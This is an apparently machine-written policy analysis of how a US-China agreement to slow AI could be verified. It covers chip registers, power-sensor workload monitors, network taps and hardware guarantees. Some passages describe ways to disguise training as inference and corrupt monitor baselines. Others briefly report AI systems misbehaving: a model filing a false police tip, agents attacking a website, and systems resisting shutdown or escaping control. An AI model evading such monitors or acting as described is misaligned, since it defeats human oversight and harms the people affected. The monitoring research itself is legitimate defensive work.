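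Chip tracking has a poor record under American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s (90 per cent range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, though courts have yet to test most of these allegations.

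The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes investigators find about a quarter of all smuggling, a figure based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. As a check, it estimated the trade from the number of Chinese dealers and what each sells. That gave about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the reported diversions.

If only 1 per cent of 660,000 smuggled chips stayed off a register, those 6,600 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in under two days.

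Some of the checks that failed were weak. In one case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of selling about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Bangkok that sent them to China. The employees allegedly used a hairdryer to peel the labels off real servers and stuck them on dummies to fool compliance officers. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that officials argue Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space the servers required. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan is not a warning sign. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports that local salespeople, who have an interest in the sale, often carry out the inspections.

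Independent inspectors who compared deliveries with electricity supplies would probably do better. Trade statistics can help too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. But such discrepancies may be found too late for a response.

The smuggling figures also don't directly show how often an agreement would be broken. Smugglers hide chips from the American government, but not necessarily from the Chinese government, and Chinese law allows dealers to sell them. China could therefore register smuggled chips if an agreement let it do so without penalty. A register of chips inside China would still miss computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Until November 2026, data centres in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without an American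 licence and rent them out to Chinese customers, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

Chips could also report their own location. By December 2025 Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated software that indicates which country a chip is in, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). Customers would choose whether to install it, so an owner could hide a chip by not installing the software. MIRI's treaty therefore relies on customs records, police work, spies and whistleblowers to find existing chips.

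Satellites and power records are most useful for finding large data centres. They could reveal a secret 140-megawatt site by its buildings, power lines and waste heat, but a 1.4-megawatt site could be mistaken for a factory.

One objection to this search is that old chips will soon matter little, because new computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. The MIRI proposal replies that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock. A hidden cluster that could break the limit this year could still break it after its share had fallen by 90%.

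### Seeing what the chips are doing

Scher and Thiergart say physical inspections of data centres could begin at once if governments granted access. Finding inspectors might be harder. Uppsala University (2026) puts the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

An inspector who has counted the chips still doesn't know whether they are training a new model or running an existing one for customers (inference), because the two look the same from outside. Two experiments in 2026 show that a sensor on a chip's power cable can distinguish them.

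Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current that an Nvidia H200 chip drew while it trained or ran 17 models and did 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of current, their software could distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways. The software detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time without earlier examples of them. It detected the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, until the researchers added a rule that raised the rate to at least 98 per cent.

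The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a four-month run would take five and a half to 13 months. Monitoring can therefore reduce the gains from cheating even when it fails to detect it.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried a method that needs no examples of cheating. The inspector records how a chip behaves during permitted work, and the software then flags anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. In continuous use, it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among ordinary work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

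That false-alarm rate is low for one chip but far too high for a data centre. If it held for 10,000 chips, inspectors would face about 27,000 false alarms a day. The rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but even one false alarm per chip per year would mean about 27 a day. Kimpson also found that an operator who corrupts the original recording can make the monitor miss training without giving any warning. Testing the monitor on known training runs reveals some of these failures but not all.

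Both experiments used a single chip hosted by the same company, Amodo, and neither tested its detector against an opponent who kept adjusting the disguise to evade it. They show that the signal exists but don't yet give a detection probability for a rival government's data centre.

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that it is enough to know whether chips are training, or how many operations they have done. An agreement might also restrict which models a country runs and what it uses them for. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, therefore proposes a system that can check individual computations without showing them to the rival:

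1. Devices called network taps copy everything that passes between a group of chips and the outside world.
2. The taps turn the data into hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the data change but don't reveal them. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspecting state picks hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers at the site.
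4. Each side supplies some of these computers, and a third party may add its own. They repeat the computation and release a verdict only if they agree.

The operator can't know in advance which records the inspectors will choose, so the inspectors have a good chance of finding a false record by checking a small sample. If one record in 1,000 is false, a random check of 1,000 records has a 63 per cent chance of including a false one, and a check of 5,000 has a 99 per cent chance.

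Cankaya's targets are for the system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to install. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that a demonstration tap would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

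Tests of larger systems have begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's pilot, which combines taps and repeated computation on a rack of H200s. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

Training will probably be harder to check this way than inference. It uses more chips, and they exchange far more data than the taps would capture on the links to customers. In an online discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, a participant suggested starting with inference and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready. Under an agreement about the pace of development, that would leave training, the main activity, unobserved while it happened.

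A mismatch wouldn't prove cheating either, since a faulty chip or a software error could cause one, and a side that cheated could blame the equipment. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate each anomaly and decide whether error or malice caused it, but leaves the design of that procedure to others.

### Building the checks into the chips

Some of the hardware needed for checking limits is already on sale. Confidential computing encrypts data so that even the data centre's owner can't read it. The hardware also produces a signed record of the software it loaded, so a remote inspector can check what is running without seeing the data.

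Nvidia's H100 offered this protection but left the chip's main memory and its direct links to other chips unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The next generation, Blackwell, protects both, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

But companies developed confidential computing to protect customers, and it doesn't stop a government from running a secret project on other machines. The signed record depends on trust in Nvidia, an American company. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust a commercial manufacturer to resist foreign governments, let alone its own. Researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but have succeeded only with very simple chips.

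Software can sometimes avoid that problem. Lawfare reports that the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated a check whose code the parties could inspect beforehand, so each knew what it would reveal. Zero-knowledge proofs go further by letting one party prove a statement about a computation without disclosing anything else. They still require far too much computation to be used for AI, according to IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*.

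A more ambitious proposal is to put a separate guarantee processor in a tamper-proof case with each AI chip. The processor would monitor the chip and report whether it followed the rules, or stop it from breaking them. Proponents call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, and unlike the power sensors, it is still a design.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers how rivals might trust such a device. They could design it together and justify each choice, or each could supply its own processor and have the chip lock if the two gave different results. In the paper's example, duplication might raise the cost of the protection from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. Inspectors would watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they tested one device in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch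 of 1,000 compromised devices but only a 10 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 100. A hundred chips is a small number for training, but a thief might need to compromise only one to extract a powerful model.

A government that physically holds the chips could eventually break into some of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the protection can still be useful if an attack leaves traces that inspectors can find later. Inspectors would need to see the chips again to find those traces, so a register of chips and regular visits would still be necessary.

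Chips that can stop themselves also raise the fear that a hidden flaw in the licensing mechanism might let one country switch off another's data centres. States could more easily accept chips that only report. But neither kind would help with the millions of chips already in use, which states would have to replace, retrofit or watch by other means.

### Progress that needs fewer chips

Even a perfect count of chips becomes less useful as developers find more efficient methods. The MIRI proposal uses an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after four years, a run of 1.2 × 10²² operations could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. A secret project would move up about one row in the table above every two years, shrinking from a site the size of an energy-intensive factory to a few racks.

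Progress can also come in jumps. The same proposal cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

States could lower the limit each year, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. MIRI's researchers consider that undesirable and perhaps impossible, so their treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training used only approved methods. MIRI's researchers think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a small, loyal team might leave little trace, and a better algorithm may fit in a short file.

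AI that does AI research weakens that argument further, because the number of skilled people no longer limits the amount of research. This research is also hard to see from outside. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI self-improvement may consist of permitted models writing code and running small experiments on permitted chips. Even a company's own government may know little about it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that disclosure rules don't cover most of the relevant information.

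Several American proposals would change this. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would require developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their research, and report any major change within four business days. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would have a federal centre measure self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Like other domestic oversight, such reports would not by themselves convince Beijing.

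Cankaya's system would partly address this problem, because AI researchers need chips and their work would leave records. Inspectors could have software read a sample of those records inside the sealed computers, and have better software reread them years later. It would still be difficult to judge what the work was for, because code that makes training cheaper may look much like code that makes a commercial service cheaper. Cankaya regards the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to detect.

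The MIRI proposal favors stopping AI development before AI can automate much of that work. After that point, according to the proposal, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

### Which cheating inspectors could catch

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The experiments of 2026 support that timetable for declared sites, but they provide much less evidence about hidden chips and none about secret research. The table gives a rough judgement of each way of cheating.

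| Way of cheating | When inspectors could catch it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A secret site with 100,000 chips | Now, in most cases | Intelligence may come too late |
| A large training run at a declared site | Now, with inspectors permanently on site; with less intrusion after some years | False alarms and access to secrets |
| A secret cluster of about 1,000 chips | After some years, if states trace old chips as well as new ones | Smuggled and unregistered chips |
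| Forbidden research by AI on declared chips | After some years at best, and only in part | Judging what the work is for |
| A better algorithm found by a small, loyal team | Perhaps never | Almost no physical evidence |

Baker and colleagues recommend combining methods so that each covers the others' weak points. Two independent checks that each catch half of all violations would together catch 75 per cent. The gain disappears if the same trick defeats both checks, such as keeping chips off a register that both rely on.

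The chance of detection depends on how a state cheats, and a state that decides to cheat will choose the route with the best balance of gain and risk. If a cheat loses 9 when detected, as in the earlier example, a 90 per cent chance of detection deters any route with a net gain below 8.1, while a 10 per cent chance deters only those with a net gain below 0.9. States can therefore tolerate secret research that they can't detect, provided it brings little advantage without a large training run, which they can detect. But a state could save up its discoveries and use them on its declared chips the day it left the agreement. If its secret research had kept to the historical pace, two years of discoveries would make each of those chips as effective as nine without them.

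## What the United States and China have built and what they expect

Power sensors and chip counts can support an agreement only if governments make companies submit to them. Neither the United States nor China had built a system for doing so by December 2026. Both regulate AI, but mostly when a company releases a product. A race to AGI would take place largely in the research and training before release.

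### Four kinds of oversight

RAND recommends compute registries, licensing, facility audits and incident reporting. The US federal government relies on an executive order of June 2026 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September. California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. China's main rules for systems such as chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued in 2023. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act gives a public authority more power over the developers of general-purpose models.

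| | US federal | California | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute registry | None for chips at home; licences for some exports | None | Registers algorithms, not chips | Developers report models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Licensing | None; developers may offer models for testing | None; large developers publish safety plans | Security assessment and filing for some public services | None, but the Commission can restrict a model's sale |
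| Audits | Outside auditors, under a voluntary accord | Large developers disclose how they use outside assessors | Regulators can inspect providers and ask about data and algorithms | The Commission can evaluate models |
| Incident reports | No general duty | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within hours for serious network incidents | Developers of the most powerful models report serious incidents |

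President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report very large training runs and clusters of chips, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The American government now has better records of some chips meant for China than of chips at home. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped.

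Public anger about data centres may produce part of a register anyway. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill that would make data centres disclose their energy and water use, which would help an inspector estimate how many chips a site could run. This oversight would not count as a burden of restraint in RAND's model, because the motive for it has nothing to do with China.

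Licensing is further off. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly gives no authority for compulsory licences. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

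The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Several companies already submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI wants the government to make such tests compulsory for the most powerful models. Even compulsory tests would show only what a finished model can do, and a rival would also want to know how soon its successor will arrive.

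China's rules are closer to licensing than anything in American law. In 2023 China began requiring providers of public AI services that could sway opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. But the measures exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory that trained a powerful model for its own use would therefore be exempt, just as an American one could stay out of the voluntary framework.

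### What Congress might add

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would cover more of what happens inside the companies. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Completing a training run of that size within a year takes thousands of H100 chips. Developers would have to report incidents and accept independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

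Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two original sponsors, is rewriting it. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. These requirements would be valuable for an agreement with China because recursive self-improvement may determine how fast a race to AGI moves and is hard to detect by satellite or by counting chips.

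The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. The pause would be one-sided, since the bill doesn't make it depend on what China does.

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Trump can still veto bills. As of 2 December, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

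The federal government has tried to limit state AI regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law that requires less testing, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The original FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from adding their own requirements for audits and incident reports, but Trahan's version would let stricter state laws stand.

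This dispute matters abroad because oversight reassures a rival only if the rival expects it to last. China would have little reason to rely on reports made under a U.S. state law if the federal government might strike that law down.

### Auditors that a rival would believe

The White House accord is strongest on audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: a company monitors its own models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the results. The accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing.

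Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, stresses that the accord is voluntary. After a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) compares the accord with the voluntary pledges that Biden obtained from many of the same companies in 2023. The new accord goes further in that the companies promised to embed outside experts who can raise the alarm, an idea taken from the IAEA's nuclear inspectors. But those inspectors work for an international body, whereas Trump described the AI companies as "policing each other".

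The auditors will check whether a company's safeguards work, but an agreement would require checking what the chips in a building are doing, which RAND's facility audits would help to establish. A company with excellent safeguards could pass the first kind of audit while developing AI at full speed.

China's regulators have legal powers to inspect AI providers, but Washington would have to rely on the Chinese government's account of what they found. The EU is better placed to produce evidence that neither rival controls. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

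These powers depend on access to the European market, so a state could avoid them by never selling a secret project's model there. They may not even cover research by companies that do sell in Europe. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think a research exemption protects the companies' internal testing. If they are right, the EU has the same gap in oversight as China.

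### Reports that arrive late

A case from July 2026 shows that even a company that wants to find its mistakes may be slow to find them. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

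California's law probably wouldn't have required a report. It counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The 15-day deadline starts when the company discovers the incident, so a company that takes two months to notice can still report on time. New York passed a similar law in 2025 with a 72-hour limit, which also does nothing to speed up discovery.

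In Gan's simulated pause, a two-month delay in responding to an alarm greatly shortens cooperation. Unlike Anthropic, a company that had cheated on purpose would also be hiding the evidence.

Sanger writes that companies have discovered nearly all recent cases of misbehaving AI agents after the fact. The incidents may still help, because they give governments a domestic reason to demand better records. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report cybersecurity incidents, and a framework by Senator Maria Cantwell would have them promptly report unsafe self-improvement and losses of control over autonomous agents.

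### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, discussed AI at the White House on 24 and 25 September 2026. Before that, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency".

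According to War on the Rocks (2026), the two governments published different accounts of what their leaders agreed. The United States announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China was vaguer, saying that the countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, and affirming that AI must stay under human control.

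It is unclear whether the November exchange took place or what it produced. Its stated purpose was to exchange views, so even a successful meeting may not have brought the two countries closer to a limit on development.

Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI", so the term here doesn't mean AI far beyond human ability. On 29 September Trump ordered American agencies to do the same where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, defines superintelligence partly by its ability to speed up AI research and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Negotiators who wanted to limit "SI" would first have to agree whether they meant all AI or only the most dangerous kind.

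War on the Rocks classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. Arms control, by contrast, restricts what states may build or deploy, and usually includes ways to verify and enforce the restrictions. The September measures include no verification or enforcement, and they don't limit how fast either country can develop AI.

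The Cold War offers examples of how confidence-building can help. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States used it to prevent misunderstandings during the Middle Eastern wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two sides agreed to create centres for reducing nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended the centres' role to cyber incidents. President Obama used the link between the centres in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

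An incident channel would help meet the compliance condition mainly by reducing false alarms. If a runaway AI agent attacked a Chinese network, an early call could persuade Beijing that nobody in Washington had ordered the attack. If such calls halved the chance of wrongly accusing a complying state from 10 to 5 per cent, the detection probability needed to deter cheating in the earlier example with a shared danger would fall from 32 to 27 per cent. But a state could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate breach as an accident, so the other side would still need its own evidence.

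According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American military operation against Iran. The danger of such false alarms may be reason enough to have a hotline, even if the two countries never agree to slow down.

RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) describes a November 2024 agreement as a possible foundation for broader talks. In it, the two countries' leaders affirmed that humans should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. Neither country is known to have wanted AI to make those decisions, so the agreement required them to give up little, whereas a limit on AI development would require both to give up something they want.

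An article in War on the Rocks argues that the great powers are unlikely to accept such a limit soon. They have shown little interest in new arms control since New START expired, cheating is hard to detect because AI has so many uses, and nobody knows how large AI's military advantages will be. Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that a European agreement called for. Yet such a refusal can be a useful warning that a state's intentions may have changed.

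### Calls to slow down

Two weeks before the summit, Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI development in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026) describes the plan's three steps. AI companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, leading companies would coordinate on safety standards and limit unchecked development, and governments would cooperate internationally.

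Amodei wanted companies to have time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it, but didn't ask them to stop training models. The essay's main reasons were AI's growing ability to improve itself and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

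Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk both agreed publicly. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, and the White House accord later included a version of this idea. Coordination between companies is the harder part of the plan. Each company could lose a great deal of money by falling behind, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared.

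Trump rejected the warning within hours, saying that "very negative forces" were raising dangers that wouldn't happen. He conceded that the government could add guardrails but wanted to keep America's lead over China. A day later he wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*). He considered "a strong and smart president" the only guardrail AI needs (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*).

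In RAND's terms, the United States may have more control over its industry than it can prove to a rival. A president may be able to stop an American company, but power that a president uses at will produces no record of what the companies are doing, and Beijing couldn't inspect Trump's judgement.

China objected to a different part of the essay, Amodei's proposal to keep restricting its access to advanced AI technology. The Chinese foreign ministry rejected any attempt to curb the country's development, and the state-backed *Global Times* called the approach a "Cold War" mentality. At a summit of the BRICS countries in New Delhi, Xi called for open-source AI and mentioned a worldwide pact on AI governance, according to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*.

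Both governments favour some form of cooperation, but neither has publicly offered to slow down on terms the other has accepted. Trump said before the summit that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was also China's position. Public statements are poor evidence of what a government would accept in private, because a state that hopes for a good bargain has reason to seem content without one.

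The United States could act without waiting for an agreement, for example by limiting computing power. ChinaTalk also considers letting companies develop models at the same speed but release them later. This might maintain or even widen the American lead, because Chinese laboratories would have to wait longer for models to learn from.

Delaying a model's release gives society more time to prepare, but it wouldn't slow the race, because the company could keep using the unreleased model to build the next one. ChinaTalk still expects American regulation to move toward delayed release. If delays grew longer, a Chinese observer might reasonably conclude that the Americans were hiding their progress, unless outsiders could see what was happening inside the laboratories.

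Britain wants to begin with a wider group of countries. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The United States and China both belong to the G20.

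RAND's model requires disclosure and independent checks, among other things, and a compact could give both rivals a reason to build them without either having to go first. The Chemical Weapons Convention did something similar with its national authorities, but it is a binding treaty with inspectors. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law. If every country waits for the principles, none will have the records to show that it is following them.

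### How near AGI seems

Trump often says that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. These phrases show that both governments value winning, but not when either expects the race to end. In RAND's model, that expectation determines whether a threat of later punishment can work.

European leaders have been more specific. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a budget conference in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. That description is loose, however, and AI could fit it without being able to replace people in most work.

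Better-defined evidence points to very different dates:

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, an organisation that tests AI models | The length of task, mostly in software, that AI completes half the time | Doubles about every 3.6 months |
| OpenAI | The company's own target for an automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | When AI will outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |

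METR measures task length by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it found that public models could handle new, harder tasks of up to 27 hours. If task length kept doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year, AI would reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in the autumn of 2028. It would still fail half of them, and success in software tasks with checkable answers doesn't guarantee success in diplomacy, medicine or commanding an army.

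OpenAI's date, from *Research acceleration* (2026), is a goal, not a forecast. OpenAI needs investors, so it has reason to sound ambitious, but it also knows more than outsiders about its unreleased models. An automated AI researcher wouldn't be AGI, but it could speed up the work that leads to AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) polled its panel in April and May. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The medians are conditional on the milestone arriving this century, and reaching it requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every one of these occupations. AGI as RAND defines it only has to replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, so it could arrive years earlier, and all three results could be right.

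A government that chose the wrong forecast could badly misjudge its rival. In the earlier illustration, cheating has a net gain of 2 and a detected cheat loses 1 in each later round. If a round lasts a year and the yearly chance of AGI arriving is constant, a state that gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2047 would put that yearly chance at about 3 per cent. A 7 per cent chance of detection would then deter it from cheating. A state that gives AGI an even chance of arriving by March 2028 would put the yearly chance at about 40 per cent, and even certain detection would not deter it.

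Uncertainty about which of these views is right can encourage restraint. A state that considers them equally likely would have to weigh the possible loss of decades of cooperation, so a 13 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter it. But this assumes that its leaders care about losses decades away. If they consider only the next four years, the chance of detection would have to be about 80 per cent. Short political careers could therefore weaken an agreement almost as much as forecasts that AGI will arrive soon.

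Governments seem most likely to act on abilities they can test and that already threaten them. The June executive order, for example, sorts models by their cyber capabilities instead of by their distance from AGI. The Decoder thinks the debate over the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, probably influenced the order. METR's trend is closer to this kind of evidence than a panel's median is, because officials can check it again every few months and compare American with Chinese models.

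Security officials also tend to plan for the worst case they find believable. Even if a forecast of 2047 persuades them that AGI is probably far off, they may be unwilling to ignore a rival whose systems could do ten times as much next year. Each government may treat its own fast progress as ordinary business and the other's as an attempt to reach AGI first, which would endanger an agreement.
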